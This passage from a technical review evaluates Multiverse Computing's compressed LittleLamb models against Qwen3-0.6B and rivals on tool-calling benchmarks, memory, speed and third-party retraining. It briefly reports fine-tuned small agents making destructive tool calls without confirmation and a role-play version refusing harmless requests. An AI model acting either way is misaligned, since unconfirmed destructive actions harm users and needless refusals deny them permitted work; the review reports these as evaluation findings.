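The launch post gives non-thinking totals of 50.67 for LittleLamb and 29.17 for Qwen3-0.6B, a difference of 21.5 points, or 74% of the lower score. Qwen3-0.6B's total is so low because the test detected almost no tool calls in its answers.

In the relevance test, Qwen3-0.6B made a call on only 2 of the 16 questions where a suitable function was available. In the irrelevance test, it made no call on 234 of the 240 questions where no function fitted, for a score of 97.50. A program that never made a call would score 0 on relevance and 100 on irrelevance.

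In thinking mode, Qwen3-0.6B's BFCL total rises to 54.08, 2.5 points above LittleLamb's 51.55. A developer who wants the highest total and can accept the reasoning time and extra memory would therefore choose the original model. LittleLamb makes more sense when speed matters, since turning thinking off lowers its total by only about one point.

In thinking mode, LittleLamb also wrongly calls a function on 22% of the irrelevance questions, against 15% for Qwen3-0.6B. Without thinking, its rate falls to 12.5%. The thinking-mode difference between the models is a little under two standard errors, so it could be chance, but other models have changed in the same direction after training on function calls. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), three small base models in a simulated shop each made one or two destructive calls without asking for confirmation. After fine-tuning,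 they made between 6 and 45. Multiverse advises developers to validate calls before running them, and this should be a requirement for any call that deletes data or spends money.

### Was the base model unable to call functions, or just unreadable?

Qwen3-0.6B's low score without thinking could mean that it answered in ordinary sentences or that it wrote sensible calls in a form the parser didn't recognize. BFCL would score either as no call.

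With thinking turned off, Qwen3-0.6B scored 30.50 on parallel multiple questions but 12.73 on simple ones, which are easier. A model that can choose between functions and call several correctly should be able to call the only function available. So the low simple score probably has more to do with the model's format, or with it not making a call, than with its ability.

Taheri, Naaman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*, tested the same model on version 3 of BFCL with a different prompt. They told it in plain instructions to answer with a JSON list of functions and arguments, or an empty list if it needed no function. This table compares their non-thinking results with those on Multiverse's card.

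| Test, non-thinking mode | Qwen3-0.6B, Multiverse | Qwen3-0.6B, Taheri and colleagues | LittleLamb, Multiverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 12.73 | 53.7 | 70.55 |
| Multiple | 20.00 | 68.0 | 80.50 |
| Parallel | 18.00 | 65.0 | 71.50 |
| Parallel multiple | 30.50 | 62.5 | 70.50 |
| Live simple | 4.65 | 50.0 | 62.02 |
| Live multiple | 11.02 | 29.1 | 50.43 |

With plain instructions, the base model averages 62 instead of 20 on the four non-live categories, and LittleLamb's lead shrinks from 53 points to 11. Most of the advertised gain on these questions could therefore come from learning the expected answer format, which a developer could also get from the base model by rewriting the prompt. LittleLamb keeps a larger lead, about 21 points, on the live multiple questions.

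The comparison isn't exact, because Taheri and colleagues refined their prompt on BFCL, which may have raised their scores, and didn't test LittleLamb. They also published no non-thinking result for Qwen3-0.6B with its built-in call format. In thinking mode with that format, the model averaged 72 on the non-live categories in their tests, close to the 75 on Multiverse's card. So Multiverse's thinking baseline looks sound, and the problem is specific to non-thinking mode.

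*Small agents should know what their tools do* reports a similar result for Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model. The official BFCL software found no calls in the model's answers and gave it zero. When the researchers read the same answers more leniently, it scored 24.7 on the non-live questions. Fine-tuning raised the official score to 74.5, so about a third of that gain was only a change of format. The rest was a real improvement, and the same may be true of LittleLamb.

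Multiverse could resolve much of this by publishing the base model's answers. Its model card doesn't specify how the models received the functions. EvalScope can pass them through a model's built-in call format or write them into an ordinary prompt. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports the better result of the two methods for every model that supported both. The same approach would have made Qwen3-0.6B a fairer baseline.

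### The BFCL totals look too high

Multiverse's category scores and totals are hard to reconcile under EvalScope's formula. The single-turn questions can contribute at most 30 points. LittleLamb's non-thinking scores give it about 21 of those, assuming it did as well on the unlisted irrelevance questions as on the listed ones. To reach its total of 50.51, it would need to average about 42% on the multi-turn and agentic tasks, and scores for those tasks aren't on the card. Qwen3-0.6B in thinking mode would need about 46%.

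Those numbers are implausible for models this small. In a sample run in EvalScope's manual, with 10 questions per category, Alibaba's much larger qwen-plus scored 37.5% on multi-turn tasks and 35.8% on agentic ones. Qwen reports a BFCL v4 total of 25.3 for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a newer and larger model than Qwen3-0.6B. According to *Toolcall-2B*, Qwen3.5-2B scores 33.85. LittleLamb's total is about the same as the 50.3 that Qwen reports for Qwen3.5-4B, which has more than 13 times as many parameters.

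Multiverse's totals may give every question equal weight. Most BFCL questions are single-turn, so a model could then reach 50 while failing nearly all the long tasks. This is a guess, but it would fit the scores. Until Multiverse explains the calculation, it is safer to compare its totals only with each other, not with other developers' BFCL v4 scores. FunctionGemma's total of 27.03 needs the same caution, because Multiverse credits it to Google's model card, but the copy of that card on Unsloth's page has only the ten category scores.

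### Customer-service tasks

The τ²-Bench result is better evidence for the tool-calling model than the 74% figure. LittleLamb completes 26.67% of the tasks without thinking, while Qwen3-0.6B completes 15.50% without thinking and 19.59% with it. With each model in its better mode, LittleLamb leads by 7 points. The benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, so a lead of that size is near the limit of what chance could produce.

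Thinking lowers LittleLamb's score to 18.70, and Multiverse doesn't explain why in the model card. Long reasoning gives a small model more chances to lose track of a conversation or reach its token limit before it acts, but Multiverse would have to examine the transcripts to find out whether either caused the drop.

It is also unclear how much skill the lower scores represent. The company's rules require the agent to refuse some requests, and an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state for those. The score also depends on the simulated customer, and Multiverse doesn't name the model that played that role. In any case, a model that fails almost three-quarters of its tasks isn't ready to run a service desk by itself. Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model scores 79.9 on the same benchmark.

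### Where the company's documents disagree

Multiverse published a press release, a launch post and the model cards for the same release, and they differ on several points.

| Subject | Press release or launch post | Tool-calling card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B on BFCL v4, thinking | 51.95 | 54.08 |
| LittleLamb on BFCL v4, non-thinking | 50.67 | 50.51 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The tool-calling model beats Qwen3-0.6B | No score |
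| Spanish | All three models support it | Not yet tested for tool calling |

The first difference matters most because it changes how far LittleLamb trails Qwen3-0.6B in thinking mode. The gap is 0.4 points with the launch post's baseline, which is practically a tie, and 2.5 points with the card's. The category scores fit the smaller gap better, since LittleLamb does slightly better on the calls and slightly worse on irrelevance. The two baselines may come from separate runs, which can score differently because the models pick tokens partly at random. This could also explain the small difference in LittleLamb's own non-thinking score.

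The card lists four sampling settings for BFCL, but according to EvalScope's manual, the benchmark accepts only the temperature and ignores the other three.

### Mobile Actions

Multiverse's main claim for the mobile model concerns Mobile Actions, a public Google dataset of phone commands. Its seven functions are turning the flashlight on, turning it off, creating a contact, sending an email, showing a place on the map, opening the Wi-Fi settings and creating a calendar event. According to Google's fine-tuning guide, each example contains the available functions, context such as the current date and time, the user's request and the correct call. The model needs the date to interpret requests like "lunch tomorrow".

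Google reports that fine-tuning on this dataset raised FunctionGemma's accuracy from 58% to 85%. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee later tested the models on the 961 examples set aside for evaluation. They required every function name and argument to match exactly, and measured accuracy of 58.8% for the original FunctionGemma and 90.3% for a published fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned version did worst on map requests (74.3%), where the model has to copy or rephrase the name of a place. Accuracy on creating contacts improved the most, from 36.8% to 90.7%.

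Multiverse says the mobile model outperforms FunctionGemma "after equivalent fine-tuning", both with and without thinking. Neither the press release nor the text of the launch post gives the scores, the size of the lead or the fine-tuning settings. No copy of the mobile model's card has been found either, so it is unknown whether the model beats the FunctionGemma version that scored 90.3% or only a weaker one that Multiverse trained itself. At around 90% accuracy on 961 examples, a lead of less than about 3 points could be due to chance.

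The claim is plausible, because LittleLamb has about twice as many parameters in its layers as FunctionGemma and starts from a stronger base model. But Mobile Actions is not a demanding test once a model has been trained for it. Thimble, which has only 48 million parameters, has a reported score of 86.3% on the same 961 examples. It scores just 23.5% on BFCL's single-turn questions, so success with seven familiar functions is weak evidence that a model can handle new ones.

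Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of functions can make it worse at others. On the 15 additional phone functions that Rezagholizadeh and Samiee tested, the fine-tuned FunctionGemma scored 17.2%, while the version without that training scored 29.3%. They suspect that the fine-tuned model falls back on functions it was trained on, such as opening the Wi-Fi settings, when the user wants something else. Training on both sets together mostly solved this, and the model scored 76.5% on the new functions and 82.3% on Google's. A developer who wants LittleLamb to control a phone should therefore train it on every function the app will offer.

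### What sets the mobile model apart

According to Multiverse Computing, the mobile model has the same compressed architecture as the other two and differs only in its packaging. The only file format named in the launch post is BF16, a standard 16-bit format, so the BF16 version would take up as much space as an ordinary 16-bit copy of the general model. The company doesn't say what else the packaging involves.

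The mobile model has probably had some function-call training too. Like the tool-calling model, it beats both Qwen3-0.6B and FunctionGemma on BFCL v4 and τ²-Bench in non-thinking mode, according to the launch post. Compression alone is unlikely to have fixed Qwen3-0.6B's failure to make readable calls in that mode. But in the post, Multiverse mentions extra fine-tuning only for the tool-calling model and doesn't say whether the downloadable mobile model includes the training on Mobile Actions.

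The two announcements also differ on whether the model was available at launch. The press release gives a download address for all three models, while the launch post lists only the general and tool-calling models as available. In September 2026, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee wrote that, to their knowledge, FunctionGemma was the only openly released model under a billion parameters that its own developers had fine-tuned for phone actions. They may have overlooked LittleLamb Mobile, or the version trained for Mobile Actions may not be public. It is also unclear whether Multiverse ever released the offline version it promised for its CompactifAI app.

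## Memory, speed and outside use since May 2026

LittleLamb's parameters take up half as much memory as Qwen3-0.6B's, but the overall saving shrinks as the model handles more text. Total memory falls by about 43% for one user with a short conversation, but by about 12% for a server handling 16 conversations, because both models need the same amount of working memory for the text. Multiverse tested the server case and found only a slight improvement. No one appears to have published measurements of LittleLamb on a phone.

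### The company's speed test

Multiverse ran LittleLamb and Qwen3-0.6B on one NVIDIA L4, a data-center chip, using vLLM, a program that serves a model to many users. The company kept 16 requests running at once for three minutes, excluding startup and wind-down. Each request had 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

The test measured total output per second, the time for a complete answer, the time to the first token, the speed of each answer after that, and memory use. In the model card, Multiverse Computing calls the result "a slight improvement" over the original, a more modest claim than in its press release, where it advertised gains in time to first token and total output. The model card gives the values only in charts.

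vLLM normally reserves most of a chip's memory when it starts, so a plain reading would be nearly the same for both models. Multiverse instead estimated the peak as

memory = weights + share of cache in use × (memory occupied on the chip − weights)

This treats vLLM's other overhead as if it were cache, so the result is approximate.

### Why half the parameters don't mean half the memory

The company's explanation for the small gain is that the KV cache takes up more memory than the weights. The arithmetic supports this. To write each new token, the attention part of every layer needs two sets of numbers, the keys and the values, for all the earlier tokens. Software stores them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. At 16 bits, each token of text adds

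2 sets × 28 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 114,688 bytes

The hidden width, which accounts for most of what Multiverse removed, doesn't appear in this formula. All the numbers in it are the same for both models. The weights take 1.19 GB in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.59 GB in LittleLamb, which gives these totals:

| Use | KV cache | Qwen3-0.6B total | LittleLamb total | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
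| One user, 2,000 tokens | 0.23 GB | 1.42 GB | 0.82 GB | 43% |
| One user, 32,768 tokens | 3.76 GB | 4.95 GB | 4.34 GB | 12% |
| 16 users, 2,000 tokens each | 3.67 GB | 4.86 GB | 4.26 GB | 12% |

The second row is for the longest text the models support, so a single user with a very long document saves as little as the busy server does. The third row assumes that all 16 answers reach their last token together. In practice they would be at different stages, averaging about 1,500 tokens each, and the saving would be about 15%.

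LittleLamb frees 0.6 GB of memory in every row. On an L4, which has 24 GB, that is enough for two more conversations of 2,000 tokens. On a phone, the saving could determine whether the model fits in memory.

Developers can also store the cache in 8 bits, which would halve it for both models and raise the saving in the third row to 20%. Multiverse could have cut the cache itself by removing key-value heads or whole layers, although that might have reduced accuracy more. Some newer small models are designed to avoid the problem. In LFM2.5-230M, a rival from the American company Liquid AI, only 6 of the 14 blocks use attention, according to litert-community's *LFM2.5-230M*, a version that outside developers converted for phones. The other eight keep a small state that doesn't grow with the text.

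### How much faster LittleLamb could be

The same arithmetic limits the gain in speed. The chip must read all the weights and the whole cache to write one more token for each of 16 users. With 1,500 tokens per conversation, that is 3.94 GB for Qwen3-0.6B and 3.34 GB for LittleLamb. If only memory reads took time, LittleLamb would be 18% faster. For a single user, the amounts are 1.36 GB and 0.76 GB, and the possible gain rises to 80%.

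Real speed gains are probably smaller. Both models have 28 layers, so the chip has to start roughly the same number of operations for every token, and with matrices this small, the time spent starting them matters.

The time to first token could improve more than the output speed, because the chip processes the whole prompt at once and arithmetic becomes the main limit. Processing a 1,000-token prompt takes about 46% less arithmetic with LittleLamb than with Qwen3-0.6B. LittleLamb's layers have 52% fewer parameters to multiply by, but comparing tokens with each other takes as much arithmetic as it does in Qwen3-0.6B.

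So the test Multiverse chose shows LittleLamb at close to its worst. A test with one request at a time would have been fairer and more relevant to the devices the company targets.

### Phones

In its launch post, Multiverse Computing describes the mobile model as suited to hardware where "latency, memory, battery, and thermal budgets dominate", but the post gives no measurements of any of the four.

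The nearest substitute is litert-community's test of LFM2.5-230M, a model about a fifth smaller than LittleLamb. The 8-bit file is 266 MB and the 4-bit file is 177 MB. The speeds are for generating an answer.

| Phone and processor | 8-bit speed (tokens per second) | 8-bit peak memory | 4-bit speed (tokens per second) | 4-bit peak memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Galaxy S26, graphics chip | 122 | 444 MB | 42–44 | 406 MB |
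| Galaxy S26, main processor | 95 | 636–706 MB | 51–54 | 538 MB |
| iPhone 17 Pro, graphics chip | 143 | 610 MB | 162 | 650 MB |
| iPhone 17 Pro, main processor | 87 | 941 MB | 94 | 791 MB |

Peak memory was 1.7 to 4.5 times the size of the file, so the size of LittleLamb's weights is only a lower limit on the memory it would need. The smaller file was also much slower on the Galaxy, because the phone has to convert the 4-bit numbers back before it can use them. These results come from one or two readings per phone, but they are a good reason to measure a compressed model on the target device before choosing a format.

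LittleLamb would probably be somewhat slower than this, since it has more parameters and twice as many layers. Even at 122 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about eight seconds. An app that has to react immediately would therefore need non-thinking mode, where LittleLamb performs almost as well as its base model.

Companies' own memory figures may be unreliable. In March 2026, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* listed peak memory use of 56 MB for the 8-bit version of that model on an iPhone 13 Mini. The weights alone should take about 350 MB, so the measurement must have left most of them out. The figures for a Google Pixel 6a (328 MB, 42 tokens per second) and a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer (300 MB, 30 tokens per second), look more realistic.

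### An outside comparison with Qwen3-0.6B

The user nightmedia, who converted LittleLamb for Apple computers, also ran it on seven multiple-choice tests. *LittleLamb-mxfp8-mlx* lists the scores, as percentages, beside those of the tool-calling model and two versions of Qwen3-0.6B. A search found no other published scores from outside the company that compare LittleLamb with its base model.

| Test | Guessing | LittleLamb, 8-bit | Tool-calling, 8-bit | Qwen3-0.6B, 16-bit | Qwen3-0.6B, 8-bit |
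| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 30.9 | 28.8 | 29.8 | 29.6 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 39.3 | 37.0 | 35.4 | 35.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 50 | 43.1 | 42.4 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25 | 37.2 | 36.4 | 41.5 | 41.6 |
| OpenBookQA (basic science facts) | 25 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 34.4 | 34.8 |
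| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 65.2 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun-like gap refers to) | 50 | 55.3 | 54.3 | 53.4 | 52.9 |

LittleLamb beats the 16-bit original on four tests and loses on three. Its average is 43.2, against 42.5 for the original.

LittleLamb's higher average than Qwen3-0.6B comes entirely from BoolQ, so it isn't good evidence that the model lost nothing in compression. Without BoolQ, both models average about 43.2. About 62% of the correct answers in BoolQ's standard test set are "yes", so a model that always answered "no" would score 37.8%, which is exactly Qwen3-0.6B's score. LittleLamb's 43.1% is also worse than guessing.

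If nightmedia used the full standard test sets, only two of the other differences are too large to explain by chance: LittleLamb leads by 3.9 points on ARC-Easy and trails by 4.3 on HellaSwag. Compression may have made LittleLamb worse at predicting ordinary text, which HellaSwag tests, while healing on instructional material may have helped with the school science in ARC-Easy. This is speculation, because Multiverse hasn't disclosed the healing data.

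Tests like these usually compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, without having it write any reasoning. The near-tie is therefore consistent with Multiverse's own MMLU-Pro scores in non-thinking mode, but it provides no evidence about the loss in thinking mode.

### The role-play version

Felladrin retrained LittleLamb to play fictional characters. The training data had 15,593 conversations, including about 7,000 logs from the chatbot site Character.AI. Felladrin trained the released version on 6.88 million tokens, less than half of the data, using a single AMD chip with built-in graphics. One advantage of a model this small is that a hobbyist can retrain all of its parameters at home on modest hardware.

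Felladrin tested the new version and the unmodified LittleLamb on the same 500 questions per test.

| Test | LittleLamb | Role-play version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIQA | 68.8 | 68.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.4 | 28.6 |
| HellaSwag | 45.0 | 45.4 |

Felladrin advises reading this as no change, since the largest gap is only 1.2 standard errors. Perplexity on conversations kept out of the training data fell from 30.03 to 17.45. Part of that drop came from the model learning the conversations' format, so the drop overstates how much its role-play improved.

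The two testers also reported different scores for the same unmodified model. LittleLamb scores 48.8 on ARC-Easy in Felladrin's test and 39.3 in nightmedia's, and its HellaSwag scores differ by almost 8 points. With 500 questions, chance explains only a few points of each gap. Felladrin adjusted for the length of each answer, and nightmedia doesn't describe the scoring method. Scores from different testers can't be compared this closely, but comparisons within either table are still useful.

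### Which faults belong to LittleLamb

Felladrin published four sample answers and describes two as failures. In one answer, the model plays a cheerful librarian who is asked for a book about the old harbor and offers to make up a story instead. Another answer correctly gives Paris as the capital of France but adds that the city became the seat of the French monarchy in 1789. The monarchy was at Versailles until that year, and Paris had been the capital long before.

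Felladrin doesn't mention that a third sample contradicts its prompt. In the prompt, a lighthouse has been dark for three weeks, but in the continuation its light cuts through the gloom.

These answers come from the retrained model, and Felladrin didn't publish LittleLamb's answers to the same prompts. It is still possible to make a reasonable guess about where each fault began:

- **Wrong facts** probably come from LittleLamb. The test scores barely changed with retraining, so the model's knowledge probably didn't either.
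- **Dropping the character to be helpful** looks like a habit from Qwen3-0.6B's training as an assistant. Felladrin describes it as something the retraining failed to fix.
- **Repeating itself endlessly** probably goes back to Alibaba's model. Felladrin found that the role-play version loops unless the software penalizes repetition. The Qwen3-0.6B card, which Mungert, in *Qwen3-0.6B-GGUF*, reproduces, warns of the same problem and suggests a similar penalty.
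- **Inventing speaker labels**, such as "I:", happened about 1.2 times per nine prompts. This is more likely to come from the chat logs in the retraining data.
- **Adult or violent text** is a risk that Felladrin attributes to those logs, which nobody had filtered for content.

The role-play version is also English-only, so it provides no evidence about LittleLamb's Spanish. Hugging Face counted 93 downloads of it in the preceding month, so its outside use was still very limited.

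### Quantizing Qwen3-0.6B instead

Felladrin's files also include versions of LittleLamb itself stored in fewer bits. The 8-bit file takes up 318 MB and has a perplexity of 17.49, almost the same as the 32-bit original's 17.45. The 4-bit file takes up 212 MB, but its perplexity rises to 19.60. Felladrin calculates that this rise cancels about 21% of the improvement from retraining, even though the embedding stays at 8 bits. Felladrin recommends the 8-bit file unless the model can run only with the 100 MB saving.

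A developer could apply the same formats to Qwen3-0.6B. These formats add half a bit per parameter for scale factors, and each file needs about 6 MB for the vocabulary. Calculating size this way reproduces both of Felladrin's file sizes, so it should be accurate for the base model too.

| Storage | LittleLamb | Qwen3-0.6B (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 0.59 GB | 1.19 GB |
| 8 bits | 318 MB | 640 MB |
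| Layers in 4 bits, embedding in 8 | 212 MB | 420 MB |
| 4 bits throughout | 170 MB (estimated) | 340 MB |

Mungert offers ready-made 16-bit to 3-bit versions of Qwen3-0.6B, without quality scores. A phone-format copy in hellcoderz's *pocketsage* takes 614 MB, close to the 8-bit estimate.

At around 600 MB, the original Qwen3-0.6B at 8 bits is probably better than LittleLamb at 16. In nightmedia's tests, going from 16 to 8 bits changed none of Qwen3-0.6B's seven scores by more than half a point. If 8-bit quantization affects reasoning just as little, Qwen3-0.6B keeps its 7-point lead over LittleLamb on MMLU-Pro in thinking mode. This comparison is especially relevant to LittleLamb Mobile, because 16 bits is the only format Multiverse mentions for it.

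LittleLamb at 8 bits and Qwen3-0.6B with all its weights at 4 bits both take up around 330 MB, and the evidence doesn't favor either. With 4-bit storage, Qwen3-0.6B lost a share of its score on *UniComp*'s math test that was similar to or somewhat larger than the share LittleLamb lost on MMLU-Pro in thinking mode. However, nobody seems to have run both models on the same test, and storing the embedding in 4 bits could weaken Qwen3-0.6B further.

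Below about 250 MB, LittleLamb has the advantage. To match its 212 MB file, Qwen3-0.6B would have to average fewer than 3 bits per parameter, and models this small usually lose accuracy at that precision. litert-community tested another small model, LFM2.5-230M, on 120 instruction-following prompts and got 60.0% at 16 bits, 58.3% at 8 bits and 53.3% at 4 bits. The drop from 8 to 4 bits is only six prompts and may partly be chance, but it is consistent with Felladrin's result.

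Quantizing the weights doesn't shrink the KV cache. At 16 bits, the cache for 2,000 tokens takes 229 MB, more than the whole 4-bit LittleLamb file.

### Rivals at the end of 2026

Developers can also choose other small models, such as Liquid AI's LFM2.5-350M, released in March 2026, a month before LittleLamb, and LFM2.5-230M, released in June. In *LFM2.5-230M*, Liquid AI compares both models with others, including two from IBM's Granite series and Qwen3.5-0.8B, a successor to LittleLamb's base model.

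The table shows those results next to Multiverse Computing's. IFBench measures how well a model follows precise and unusual instructions. The company published an IFBench score only for the tool-calling model.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | IFBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LittleLamb, thinking | 31.21 | – |
| LittleLamb, non-thinking | 25.11 | – |
| LittleLamb Tool-Calling, thinking | 28.74 | 20.00 |
| LittleLamb Tool-Calling, non-thinking | 23.71 | 21.00 |
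| LFM2.5-230M | 20.25 | 38.40 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 20.01 | 40.69 |
| Granite 4.0-H-350M | 13.14 | 17.22 |
| Granite 4.0-350M | 12.84 | 15.98 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, non-thinking | 37.42 | 22.87 |

Multiverse and Liquid AI ran separate tests with no model in common to reveal differences in method, so small gaps between their results are not reliable. The larger gaps suggest that LittleLamb is better on academic questions than other models of its size, and that Liquid AI's models are much better at following instructions. Liquid AI's models also look like the stronger choice for extracting data or producing text in a fixed format, but the company advises against using them for mathematics, code or creative writing.

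Qwen3-0.6B scores about 24 on IFBench in both modes, so the tool-calling model is 3 to 4 points below its base. The test has a few hundred prompts, so a loss that small could be due to chance.

The seven small models in Liquid AI's function-calling results score between 7 and 25 on BFCL v4, which makes it seem even less likely that Multiverse calculated LittleLamb's total of about 50 in the standard way.

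Thinking mode is fragile in other small models too. Liquid AI could not finish the MMLU-Pro test for Qwen3.5-0.8B in that mode because the model kept getting stuck in loops of repeated text. LittleLamb completes the test, and thinking raises its score by 6 points. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026) describes a way to reduce such loops. The company generated several answers to each prompt, trained the model to prefer a good answer over a looping one, and then penalized repetition during reinforcement learning. The share of looping answers fell from 15.74% to 0.36%. Multiverse could try the same method if loops explain part of LittleLamb's loss.

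That Liquid AI model also competes with LittleLamb, although it has 1.2 billion parameters. In 4-bit form on a Galaxy S25 Ultra, it used 720 MB and generated 70 tokens per second, with 1,000 tokens of input and 100 of output. LittleLamb at 16 bits would need at least 710 MB for the same text. The Liquid AI model scores 49.65 on MMLU-Pro, far above LittleLamb's 31.21, although quantization may lower its score somewhat. Developers therefore have little reason to use LittleLamb at 16 bits in a phone app that can spare about 700 MB.

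Other models suit narrower needs. Zhao (2026) reports in *MobileLLM-R1* that Meta's MobileLLM-R1-950M equals or beats Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning tests after training on 11.7% as many tokens. It has more than three times as many parameters as LittleLamb. Horsey (2026), in *Needle 2 Local AI Packs a 45-Million Parameter LLM Into Just 14MB*, describes a much smaller tool-calling model that can run on a microcontroller, the kind of chip found in household devices. It turns requests into predefined actions and is not meant to be a general assistant.

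The newest open models of this size come from the American research institute Ai2, whose *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) presents a family that includes models with 275, 450 and 810 million parameters. They are base models, which continue text but have no training as assistants, so they can't replace LittleLamb in an app without further work. Only 20% of their layers use full attention, which keeps the cache small. They can handle texts twice as long as LittleLamb.

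Olmicro has a bigger advantage for researchers, who can repeat its whole training process. Ai2 published the training data, the code and 1,707 intermediate versions, while Multiverse released only finished weights. Training the 275-million-parameter model from scratch takes about a day on one server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips, not counting the later training stages.

Liquid AI releases its models under its own LFM Open License, so businesses should read the terms before using the models. LittleLamb's Apache 2.0 license is simpler for businesses.

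### Safety information

The cards for the general and tool-calling models list the same excluded uses: harmful, illegal or deceptive content, impersonating real people without their consent, high-risk decisions without human oversight, surveillance, and anything that breaks the law. Multiverse also advises developers to keep a human involved in critical applications and to test the model on their own task in both modes.

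The list does little to restrict use, because the Apache 2.0 license doesn't limit what people use the model for. Multiverse also can't monitor or withdraw the weights once someone has downloaded them.

Neither card reports a test of how often the model refuses harmful requests or produces harmful content. Qwen3-0.6B's behavior can't replace such a test, because compression changed every matrix in the model, clearly weakened its reasoning, and may have weakened its refusals as well.

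The only outside evidence on refusals comes from Felladrin, and it is limited. In 108 answers, the role-play version twice refused a harmless request, once with the words "I cannot proceed with this particular scenario". The model therefore probably kept some tendency to refuse through compression and retraining, but not one that reliably separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A useful test would give LittleLamb and Qwen3-0.6B the same mix of harmful and harmless requests, in English and Spanish and with thinking on and off, and compare how often each model refuses.
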